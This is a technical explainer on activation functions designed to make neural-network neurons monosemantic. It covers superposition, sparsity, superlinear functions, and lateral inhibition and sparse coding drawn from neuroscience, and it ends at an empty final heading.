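# Activation functions designed to reduce neuron polysemanticity

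## Neurons, features and activation functions

An activation function is the nonlinear function that a neural network layer applies to the values its neurons compute from their inputs, before passing the results on. Engineers have mostly chosen activation functions for accuracy and ease of training. A smaller group of researchers chooses them to make networks easier to understand, as part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand. Polysemantic neurons make this difficult. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so seeing that one is active reveals little about what the network has detected. Some activation functions make the neurons in a layer compete, and their designers hoped this would give each neuron a single meaning.

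Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, also known as feed-forward layers, then process each token's vector separately. These blocks contain the neurons in question.

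### An MLP block, step by step

The block receives a vector x and multiplies it by a learned matrix W₁. Engineers call this step the up-projection, because the hidden layer it leads to is wider than the input, typically four times as wide according to Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Each column of W₁ holds the input weights of one neuron, and the product of x with that column is the neuron's pre-activation. The activation function turns pre-activations into activations. A second matrix W₂, the down-projection, then multiplies each neuron's activation by an output vector belonging to that neuron and adds up the results. With the simplest common activation function, ReLU, Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes the whole block as

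FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁) W₂

For the input x = (1, 2), three neurons with input weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0.5) have pre-activations 3, −1 and 1. ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, which gives the activations (3, 0, 1). If the neurons' output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2), the block's output is 3·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(−1, 2) = (2, 2). The second neuron adds nothing for this input because its pre-activation is negative. Without the nonlinearity, the two matrices would combine into a single matrix W₁W₂, and the hidden neurons would have no distinct role.

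### The standard functions

The table applies the usual functions to the same three pre-activations. Softmax and layer norm are rarely used alone as the activation function of an MLP block, but later designs use both as components.

| Function | Formula | Result for (3, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | (3, 0, 1) |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | (3.00, −0.16, 0.84) |
| SiLU | x · sigmoid(x) | (2.86, −0.27, 0.73) |
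| SwiGLU, with linear values (2, 2, −2) | SiLU(gate) · linear value | (5.72, −0.54, −1.46) |
| Softmax | exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ) | (0.867, 0.016, 0.117) |
| Layer norm | (xᵢ − mean) / standard deviation | (1.22, −1.22, 0) |

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. They imagined a neuron that keeps its pre-activation x with probability Φ(x) and outputs zero otherwise, where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is at most x. GELU is the average output, x · Φ(x). It behaves like ReLU for large positive and large negative inputs, but it is smooth and dips slightly below zero for moderately negative ones. A close approximation is x · sigmoid(1.702x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

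Removing the factor 1.702 gives SiLU, the sigmoid linear unit. The version with an adjustable factor β in its place is called Swish, a name from *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017).

SwiGLU changes the structure of the layer as well as the activation function. Each neuron has two sets of input weights. One produces a gate, which passes through SiLU, and the other produces a linear value; the neuron's activation is the product of the two. The block therefore needs three matrices, and Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 neurons to 2,048, to keep the number of parameters equal. As the table shows, a ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, while a SwiGLU neuron can take large values of either sign, and the two signs need not mean the same thing. Shazeer preferred gated layers because they had lower loss on a text-filling task, but he offered no explanation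 for the improvement. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes that SwiGLU has since become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

ReLU, GELU and SiLU act on each neuron separately, whereas softmax turns a whole layer into positive shares that add up to one, so a neuron's share depends on all the others. If the third pre-activation in the table rises from 1 to 3, the first neuron's share falls from 0.867 to 0.495, although its own pre-activation has not changed. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) uses this effect by multiplying each pre-activation by its softmax share. A top-k activation function keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 1 the table's original values become (3, 0, 0).

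Layer norm also depends on the whole layer, but it removes overall scale, so the vector (30, −10, 10) gives the same output as (3, −1, 1).

### Features and the neurons that respond to them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "text in French" or "text in base64", an encoding of data as letters and digits. The term is hard to define precisely, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers several definitions. Calling any function of the input a feature is too broad, because it would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Limiting the term to properties that people understand is too narrow, because a network may find a useful chemical structure that no chemist has named. The paper tentatively defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledges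 that this definition is slightly circular.

They also assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector moves further along this direction when the feature is stronger. Each neuron is a direction too, since it is one of the coordinate axes. The main question for the field is whether the feature directions coincide with these axes.

A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature over its whole range of activation. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in the brain mixed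 selectivity.

A neuron's whole range matters in practice because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, many language-model neurons appear monosemantic at their strongest activations but respond more weakly to other things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that individual neurons in gated MLP layers are also polysemantic over broad ranges, even when their top activations are not.

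### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed phenomenon, and superposition is one explanation for it. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with two neurons is enough to show that the two concepts differ, although writers often use the terms interchangeably.

Suppose the layer represents two features, "text in French" and "text about football", and their directions lie along the axes. French text produces the activations (1, 0) and football text produces (0, 1), so both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes the activations to (0.71, 0.71) for French text and (−0.71, 0.71) for football text. The first neuron now rises for French and falls for football, and the second rises for both, so neither has a single meaning. The network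 has lost no information, because the two directions are still at right angles. Adding 0.71 times each activation gives 1 for French text and 0 for football text, as the first neuron did before the rotation. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic even though there is no superposition, since the layer has two dimensions for its two features.

Superposition begins when the network has to represent a third feature, say "computer code". Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the network might space them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A readout along the French direction then gives 1 for French text but −0.5 for football text, where it should give 0. This error is called interference. A ReLU on the readout would remove it by setting −0.5 to zero, and the network could tell all three features apart as long as only one is present.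 But if a French text is about football, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both readouts give 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs and so rarely occur together.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable because there are more features than neurons. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition without referring to neurons, using the directions of the features and whether a decoder can read each one back.

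This distinction matters for the design of activation functions. If a layer's features are merely rotated away from its neurons, an activation function could align them with the neurons without any loss. But if the layer has more features than neurons, giving every neuron one meaning requires either more neurons or fewer features.

But rotation is harmless only where no nonlinearity acts on the coordinates. A transformer's residual stream is the running vector to which each block adds its output. One could rotate every vector in it and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weight matrices without changing what the model computes, so its axes have no particular meaning. In the hidden layer of an MLP block, however, ReLU would turn the football vector (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), and the French readout would then give 0.5 instead of 0. The activation function makes these axes special. Elhage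 and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for them. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

### Two responses

Researchers can train a model to have fewer polysemantic neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Softmax Linear Units*, on the intuition that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than dealing with it afterwards. When this works, the units that researchers can interpret are the ones the model computes with.

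The alternative is to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations later, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of many learned directions dᵢ, few of them in use at once:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector and fᵢ(x) is the strength of direction i, which the autoencoder computes with a matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons.

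They had earlier tried to train models with monosemantic neurons. Even when only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, they still found polysemantic neurons. They concluded that changing the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. But decomposition is hard to verify. Nobody knows the true features of a trained model, so it is hard to tell whether a learned direction is a real unit of the computation or a by-product of the method. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give this as their reason for returning to models with readable neurons in *Sparse Transformer*.

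### Scoring a neuron

Comparing activation functions requires a measure of how readable a neuron is. The later evidence relies mainly on three measures, all based on the text that activates a neuron, not on the neuron's effect on the model's output. The activating text can leave that effect unclear. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

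In a **quick human inspection**, a person looks at the texts that activate a neuron most and decides whether a clear hypothesis explains them. A model's score is the fraction of its neurons that pass. This method misses whatever a neuron does at lower activations.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write a short explanation of a neuron from texts that activate it. GPT-4 then predicted, from the explanation alone, how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The **explanation score** is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless explanation. If a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the score is 0.97, even though the prediction misses the weaker response. Because a few large activations dominate the correlation,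 the score can be high even when the explanation omits a second meaning to which the neuron responds only weakly.

The **detection score** is a less demanding test than the explanation score. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give a language model an explanation and a set of whole texts, and ask which texts activate the unit. Korznikov and colleagues use 20 fresh texts per neuron, 10 that activate it and 10 that do not, and average the share of correct answers over 100 neurons. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor detection score, though it would be a respectable explanation score. Paulo and colleagues compared both scores with human ratings of 81 explanations, all for sparse-autoencoder features, and found rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for the explanation score. An explanation that identifies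 the right kind of text but the wrong word in it can still get a perfect detection score.

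## Why the choice of nonlinearity could align features with neurons

Mathematically, an activation function that acts on each neuron separately gives a layer a privileged basis, but features need not align with it. Some further pressure has to align them, and researchers have proposed several sources for it, though these proposals are much less certain than the mathematical result.

### The freedom to rotate

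In a layer without an activation function, the next weight matrix can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden vector, not just a rotation. The training loss therefore does not favor readable neurons over mixtures of them.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out how much of this freedom survives each activation function σ. They looked for the invertible matrices A that have a partner B such that

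σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

When B exists, the next weight matrix can undo the change that A made.

| Activation function | Changes that the next layer can undo |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering neurons and rescaling each by a positive number |
| Sigmoid | Reordering neurons |
| Powers such as x² | Reordering neurons and rescaling each by any non-zero number |

*Relative Representations* (2024) reports that GELU, too, allows only reordering and rescaling. None of these changes mixes one neuron with another. For ReLU, a single input rules out a 45-degree rotation. ReLU turns (0, −1) into (0, 0), which every matrix B leaves at zero. Rotating first gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0), so no B can make the two sides equal.

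Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They changed one layer's weights by either an allowed reordering and rescaling or a random rotation, then froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The classifier lost much less accuracy after the allowed changes than after the random rotation.

They also compared neurons with rotated combinations of neurons, counting how many matched visual concepts that people can name. Earlier work had found that individual neurons match such concepts more often than random combinations do. This advantage disappeared in a version of the image classifier ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the output of its residual blocks. It was also absent in ConvNeXt, which has no activation function at that position. This is direct evidence that, at least in image models, the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes more meaningful than other directions,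 but it does not show that each neuron has only one meaning.

Another of their experiments suggests that alignment is incomplete. They connected the early layers of one trained classifier to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. If both networks had learned the same features and represented each one with a single neuron, reordering and rescaling the neurons would have been enough to connect them. Doing so lowered accuracy by less than about 10% at most layers, but an unrestricted linear map did significantly better. Features spread over several neurons would explain the gap, although the two networks may also have learned partly different features.

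Extra neurons restore some of the freedom to rotate. For any number u, max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u, so two ReLU neurons with opposite input weights can pass a number through unchanged. A set of such pairs can do this in any rotated coordinates. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) derived a criterion for ReLU networks under which the rotated and unrotated pairs are equivalent. More generally, they showed that networks with spare neurons can compute exactly the same function while their hidden layers have almost unrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. Under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights makes the pattern unique again. Whether a network's neurons are readable therefore depends on an additional preference among networks that compute the same function.

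### Limiting how many neurons are active

Elhage and colleagues proposed several properties of an architecture that might encourage features to align with neurons. One is activation sparsity. If only a few neurons can be active at once, a feature spread over four neurons uses four of the available places instead of one. A penalty on the sum of absolute activations has a similar effect. For an activation vector of length 1, that sum is 1 if the vector lies on one neuron's axis, but 2 if four neurons are active at 0.5 each.

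This reasoning is about one feature at a time, and it can fail when many are present together. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, trained small networks with a sparsity penalty. The penalty separated six categories when only one was present at a time, but it did not separate six independent quantities that varied on every input.

Aligning features with neurons gives a lower average penalty unless the features are present very often. Suppose there are two features, each taking a random value between −1 and 1 when present. If both are always present, the average penalty is 1 when each has its own neuron and 0.94 when their directions are rotated by 45 degrees. If only one is present, the average is 0.5 with separate neurons and 0.71 with rotation. If the features occur independently, rotation gives a lower penalty only when each is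 present in more than about 88% of inputs. Features such as "text in base64" are far rarer than that.

But sparsity only limits how many neurons each feature uses. Several features can still share a neuron, so even when only one neuron is active, it can be polysemantic, as Bricken and colleagues found.

### Making neurons compete

Lateral inhibition, which occurs in brain circuits, goes further by making each neuron's output depend on its neighbours. For example, a simple rule subtracts half the sum of the other pre-activations from each one and then applies ReLU. The vector (2, 0, 0, 0) passes through unchanged. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same length, but each neuron receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so every output is zero. The rule therefore preserves a feature concentrated on one neuron but removes one of equal size spread evenly over four.

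*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the softmax in SoLU as competition of this kind, which encourages some neurons to specialise. However, the competition weakens features that belong together as well as features that are spread out. For example, "text in French" and "text about football" are both strongly present in a French match report. If each has its own neuron, the simple rule turns (2, 2, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 0).

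### Functions that grow faster than linearly

When the input of a superlinear function doubles, its output more than doubles. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) argue informally in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis* that such a function amplifies high activations relative to low ones and, because it acts on each neuron separately, may encourage features to line up with neurons.

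The strength of the effect is easy to derive. Suppose a feature produces a pre-activation vector of length r, spread equally over n neurons, with all entries positive. Each neuron receives r/√n, because n squares of that number add up to r². The function xᵖ turns each entry into rᵖ · n^(−p/2), so the length of the output is

√n · rᵖ · n^(−p/2) = rᵖ · n^((1−p)/2)

The table gives this length relative to the same feature on a single neuron.

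| Neurons sharing the feature | Square root (p = 0.5) | ReLU (p = 1) | Squaring (p = 2) | Cubing (p = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With ReLU, the output has the same length whether a feature sits on one neuron or is spread across several, as long as the pre-activations are positive. Squaring halves the output's length when four neurons share the feature equally, while a function that grows more slowly than linearly gives a longer output when the feature is spread. GELU is slightly superlinear for moderate inputs. It turns (2, 0, 0, 0) into a vector of length 1.95 and (1, 1, 1, 1) into one of length 1.68, though both inputs have length 2. SwiGLU is closer to squaring. Doubling its input doubles both the gate's pre-activation and the linear value, so a neuron with a large positive gate produces about four times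 the output. On this argument alone, features should line up with neurons better in SwiGLU layers than in ReLU layers.

A smaller output is not necessarily a disadvantage, though, because the next weight matrix can multiply it by √n to restore the original length, and a layer norm can also rescale it. The incentive therefore matters only if training penalizes large weights or small signals are easily lost.

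Mixing two features is harder to undo. Let their strengths be a and b. If each has its own neuron, squaring gives a² and b², and the next layer can read either one. After a 45-degree rotation, the two neurons give

½(a² + b²) + ab and ½(a² + b²) − ab

Every weighted sum of these two outputs contains a² and b² in equal amounts, so the next matrix cannot recover one without the other. But their difference is 2ab, which is non-zero only when both features are present, so the rotated neurons are more useful if the model needs to detect that combination. Squaring thus favours neurons that suit the next layer's computation, and these need not represent one input feature each. Neuroscientists have given a similar explanation for mixed selectivity, which is that mixtures allow a linear readout to compute complicated combinations.

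According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hollard and colleagues found that superlinear activation functions made features overlap more in trained image models with fewer than 1.5 million parameters, and that this overlap limited accuracy. The finding may not apply to larger models, which have more room for features, but it is evidence against a general rule that superlinearity reduces superposition.

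### More neurons and fewer connections

Even if polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons, simply enlarging the model may not fix it, because a more capable model may have a use for more features. Elhage and colleagues give this warning in a passage quoted in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They wanted more neurons without a larger model.

A commenter on the post suggested doing this with sparse connections. In a standard MLP block with a residual stream of 768 numbers, each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. If nine tenths of the weights were zero, the same number of non-zero weights could serve ten times as many neurons. Sparse weights might also directly discourage spreading a feature across many neurons, since each neuron that detects the feature needs its own input weights. The simulations by Whittington and colleagues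 do not support this second effect, because a sparsity penalty on the weights did not separate their six quantities.

An activation function cannot by itself remove connections or add neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents sparse weights as a constraint on the whole network, out of concern that constraining one layer's activations may leave the incentive for superposition in place.

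### Non-negative activity at a cost

Whittington and colleagues offer something stronger than an intuition: a proof that, under stated conditions, the cheapest code gives each neuron at most one factor. A factor here is an independent quantity that varies, such as the position or the colour of an object. The neurons' activity z depends linearly on the factors e:

z = Me + b

M contains the weights each neuron uses to mix the factors, and b is a constant baseline for each neuron. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, have mean 0 and variance σ², and range from −a to a. The neurons' activities cannot be negative, and their total variance is fixed at C to prevent the neurons from switching off. Energy use is the average of the summed squared activities.

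The proof depends on the baseline. A neuron that responds to a single factor with weight 1 needs a baseline of a to stay non-negative. A neuron that mixes two factors with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has the same variance, but sooner or later both factors will push it down at once, so it needs a baseline of 1.4a. With the lowest possible baselines, the total energy is

(1 + a²/σ²) · C + a² · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

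The first part is fixed. The second adds up, for each neuron j, the products of its weights on different factors k and l, and it is zero only if no neuron responds to more than one factor. For two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the total is 2.67 with two aligned neurons and 4.67 with the same code rotated by 45 degrees.

A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors. It assumes that the mixing preserves right angles between factors and scales them all equally, and that a linear readout of fixed total weight reconstructs the input exactly. Again, the most efficient code has at most one factor per neuron, and every factor has at least one neuron.

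The published version of this second theorem left out the condition that the activity is linear in the factors. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and the corrected paper includes a counterexample. Take two factors, rotate them by 45 degrees to obtain u and v, and use four neurons:

max(0, u), max(0, v), max(0, −u), max(0, −v)

Each neuron responds to both factors, and subtracting the third and fourth from the first and second recovers u and v exactly. These are the ReLU pairs that restored the freedom to rotate. Their energy is 2/3, half the 4/3 of the best linear code with the same readout weight. Aligned pairs would also have an energy of 2/3, so energy no longer gives a reason to prefer them.

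The theorem is seriously limited for ReLU networks because it covers neurons whose baselines are high enough that their outputs are never cut off at zero, whereas ReLU neurons routinely output zero.

Trained networks still matched the prediction in some cases the theorem does not cover. Whittington and colleagues trained five-layer ReLU networks with penalties on activity and weights. When the data were linear mixtures of the factors, every layer separated them. When the inputs were cubed, the early layers mixed the factors and only the later ones separated them. Each hidden layer had 180 to 188 neurons, more than enough to give each of the six factors its own neuron.

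A language model meets few of the theorem's conditions. Its features are not independent, and two features that never reach their lowest values together need a smaller shared baseline, so mixing them adds less activity. Standard training does not usually penalise activity. GELU allows slightly negative activations and SwiGLU allows large negative ones, so this argument and the one about superlinear growth lead to opposite conclusions about SwiGLU. Most importantly, the theorem requires at least as many neurons as factors, a condition that fails if the superposition hypothesis is right.

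### When extra features are worth more

Elhage and colleagues expect a nonlinearity to give features some incentive to align with neurons. But they also expect models to use superposition anyway if representing more features lowers the loss enough, which they acknowledge is the main weakness of the case.

For example, suppose representing an additional feature lowers the loss by 1 unit on inputs that contain it, but the feature has to share neurons with another, which raises the loss by 10 units when both are present. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, representing the feature lowers the average loss by 0.01, while the overlap raises it by 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001. An activation function would have to make the overlap more than ten times as harmful before the model did better by dropping the feature. For features that appear in 0.1% of inputs, the overlap would have to be more than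 a hundred times as harmful. The incentive to align features with neurons is therefore weakest for rare features.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also found that sparser inputs led to more superposition in small models, and that features of similar importance were more likely to share neurons. Superposition can help with computation as well as storage. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Hänni and colleagues proved that superposition lets a network emulate circuits more efficiently.

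Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally during training, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. One of the causes they identified was regularisation that encourages sparsity, which is also one of the proposed remedies for polysemanticity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* and *Spectral Superposition* both summarise this work.

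## Competition between neurons in the brain

The idea that neurons in one layer suppress each other comes from physiology. Some of the clearest measurements were made in the horseshoe crab, whose eyes have coarse facets, each with its own cluster of light-sensitive cells. *Inhibition in the Eye of Limulus* (Hartline, Wagner and Ratliff, 1956) treats each cluster as a single receptor unit that sends electrical impulses along one fibre of the optic nerve. Physiologists can count the impulses from a single unit by splitting the nerve until only one active fibre remains.

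### Lateral inhibition in the horseshoe crab

In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) recalled that he first thought the units worked independently, but then noticed that stray light in the laboratory often slowed the unit he was recording. In controlled experiments, he and his colleagues shone light on 20 to 30 units around a steadily lit one, and its firing slowed substantially. It slowed further when the light on the neighbours was brighter or reached more of them, and close neighbours had more effect on average than distant ones. Cutting the nerve fibres that run sideways between the units eliminated the effect.

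Recordings from two units at once showed that the inhibition is mutual. Over 1.5 seconds, one unit fired 53 impulses alone and 43 when light fell on both. The other fired 46 alone and 35 together. Hartline and Ratliff varied the two lights and found that each unit's loss depended on how fast the other was actually firing. Once the neighbours fire fast enough to have an effect, the rule for unit p is

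rₚ = eₚ − Σⱼ Kₚⱼ (rⱼ − tₚⱼ)

Here eₚ is the unit's firing rate without inhibition and rₚ is its rate with inhibition. Kₚⱼ is the strength of neighbour j's influence, and tₚⱼ is the rate below which that neighbour has no effect.

Suppose two units, each stimulated alone, would fire at 50 and 20 impulses per second, with K = 0.3 and no threshold. Both equations hold when the rates are about 48.4 and 5.5, which raises their ratio from 2.5 to almost 9. Contrast increases because the strongly driven unit suppresses the weak one far more than the weak one suppresses it.

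Hartline and Ratliff demonstrated this by moving the eye slowly across a pattern that changed gradually from bright to dark. When all other units were masked, the recorded unit's firing rate followed the real light levels. Without the mask, its firing rate had an extra peak and dip at the edges of the gradient, where a person looking at the same pattern sees a bright band and a dark band.

Inhibition therefore made each unit's signal depend more on relative brightness. Each unit already had its own facet, so inhibition had no mixed signals to separate.

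### Divisive normalization

In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, neurons' responses level off as the contrast of an image rises. Divisive normalization explains this by dividing each neuron's drive, its response before competition, by a measure of the whole group's activity. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, give a common version, which in slightly different notation is

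Rᵢ = γ Dᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σⱼ Dⱼⁿ)

Dᵢ is the drive of neuron i and γ is an overall gain. The constant σ prevents division by zero and sets how strong the drive must be before responses level off.

If two neurons have drives 4 and 1, with γ = 1, σ = 1 and n = 2, the denominator is 1 + 16 + 1 = 18, so the responses are 16/18 ≈ 0.89 and 1/18 ≈ 0.06. Without the first neuron, the second neuron's response would be 1/2, so competition cuts it ninefold. The first neuron's response falls only from 0.94 to 0.89. Recordings from the visual cortex show a similar effect. When experimenters add faint vertical stripes to strong horizontal ones, the neurons respond mostly to the horizontal stripes, even though the faint stripes produce a strong response by themselves.

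The exponent widens the gap between the two neurons' responses. With n = 1, the responses would be 0.67 and 0.17, the same four-to-one ratio as the drives. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* gives a typical exponent of about 2 for the primary visual cortex.

An exponent of 2 also penalises spreading a feature over several neurons, as squaring did in the previous section. The division does not add to this penalty, because the denominator is 5 for both the drives (2, 0, 0, 0) and the drives (1, 1, 1, 1).

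Experiments are needed to determine which neurons belong in the denominator. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a model to recordings from macaques viewing natural images and found that inhibition depended on the orientation of the features. This contradicts the textbook view that the pool is uniform. The model predicted responses better than models without normalization, though not as well as the best deep networks.

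Divisive normalization describes how neurons respond, but not how they come to represent particular features. Lian and Burkitt point out that modellers usually set the input weights by hand. An activation function designed to give each neuron a single meaning has to influence the weights that the network learns.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding does include learning. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, approximated each image x as a weighted sum of learned features φᵢ and minimised

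‖x − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

One of the penalties Olshausen and Field tried, S(a) = |a|, makes their objective much the same as the one sparse autoencoders later used. But a sparse autoencoder computes the strengths aᵢ in one pass, whereas Olshausen and Field adjusted them for each image until the values settled.

They trained 192 features on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten natural scenes. Most of the learned features were small edges or stripes with a particular position, orientation and width, much like the patterns that drive simple cells in the visual cortex. The method also recovered the known components of artificial images, even when those components overlapped.

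*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) considered codes with more features than the input has dimensions. The features' directions in the input must then overlap, as in superposition, but each feature still has its own neuron in the code. Sparse coding therefore separates features by having enough neurons, and does not show that competition can separate them in a layer with fewer neurons than features.

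### The locally competitive algorithm

Rozell and colleagues proposed the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which finds the strengths with a network of neurons that inhibit each other in proportion to the overlap of their features. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, describe a version in which each neuron has an internal state uₖ and an output aₖ. The output is zero until the state exceeds a threshold λ, and then equals uₖ − λ. Written as discrete steps of size η, the update is

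uₖ ← uₖ + η (bₖ − Σⱼ≠ₖ Gₖⱼ aⱼ − uₖ)

Here bₖ is the product of the input with feature k, and Gₖⱼ is the product of features k and j, which measures their overlap.

Suppose two features have unit-length directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. The input (2, 0) is twice the first feature and contains none of the second, but it still partly matches the second because of the overlap, giving b = (2, 1.2). The table uses λ = 0.2 and η = 0.5.

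| Step | States | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.40) |
| 2 | (1.38, 0.66) | (1.18, 0.46) |
| Final | (2.00, 0.12) | (1.80, 0) |

In the second step, the first neuron's output of 0.80 inhibits the second neuron by 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48, so the second neuron's state changes by 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.48 − 0.60) = 0.06. As the first neuron's output grows, this inhibition eventually pushes the second neuron's state below its threshold. A ReLU layer with the same weights and threshold would have output (1.8, 1.0), where the 1.0 is a large false response from the second neuron.

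More than one neuron can stay active. If both features are present at strength 2, both outputs settle at about 1.9. Neurons for features at right angles do not inhibit each other, so this rule, unlike the simple rule in the previous section, would not weaken "text in French" when it occurs with "text about football". It also helps when three features have directions 120 degrees apart. In that case, when two features are present together, the earlier readout gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. Their overlap is −0.5, so under this rule their neurons excite each other, and with a low threshold both outputs rise to nearly 1 while the third stays at zero.

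*Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation* (Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell, 2011) showed that LCA has desirable convergence properties. But LCA must repeat its update many times for each input, whereas an ordinary activation function needs only one pass.

### Measuring the effect on single neurons

When an activation function acts on each neuron separately, a neuron's response depends only on the dot product of its weights and the input. Adding a vector orthogonal to those weights to the input doesn't change the response, no matter how much it changes the input. Inhibition removes this limitation within a single layer, because the added vector can activate other neurons that suppress the first one.

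Paiton and colleagues compared LCA neurons with linear neurons that had identical input weights, and counted how many of 100,000 natural image patches produced at least half of each neuron's maximum response. LCA neurons responded to fewer patches, and those patches were closer in direction to their weights. Because the weights were the same, the difference cannot come from better features, but LCA's threshold may account for part of it. In a separate test with striped patterns, LCA neurons were also more selective than neurons in an autoencoder with a sigmoid activation function, though each network had learned its own weights.

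This is direct evidence that competition narrows what a neuron responds to. However, the count does not measure whether the remaining patches share a single meaning, and it excludes responses below half the maximum, where language-model neurons often have other meanings.

*Sensory coding and contrast invariance emerge from the control of plastic inhibition* separates the effect of inhibition on learning from its effect on responses. In a simulation of the primary visual cortex, a score that is higher when fewer neurons respond to an image was 0.62 with inhibition, 0.54 when inhibition was blocked but the input weights stayed the same, and 0.43 in a model without inhibition, whose neurons had learned less varied features. The variety of the features therefore affected the score more than blocking inhibition did.

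Other mechanisms can make neurons selective. *Sparse Coding and Temporal Pattern Learning Co-Mediated by Dual Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* reports a selectivity score of 0.64 in a simulated network with lateral inhibition disabled, and suggests that neurons' adaptation to their own firing was responsible. But the test inputs differed only in intensity, so the score does not show that the neurons could tell different features apart.

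### How softmax and layer norm compare

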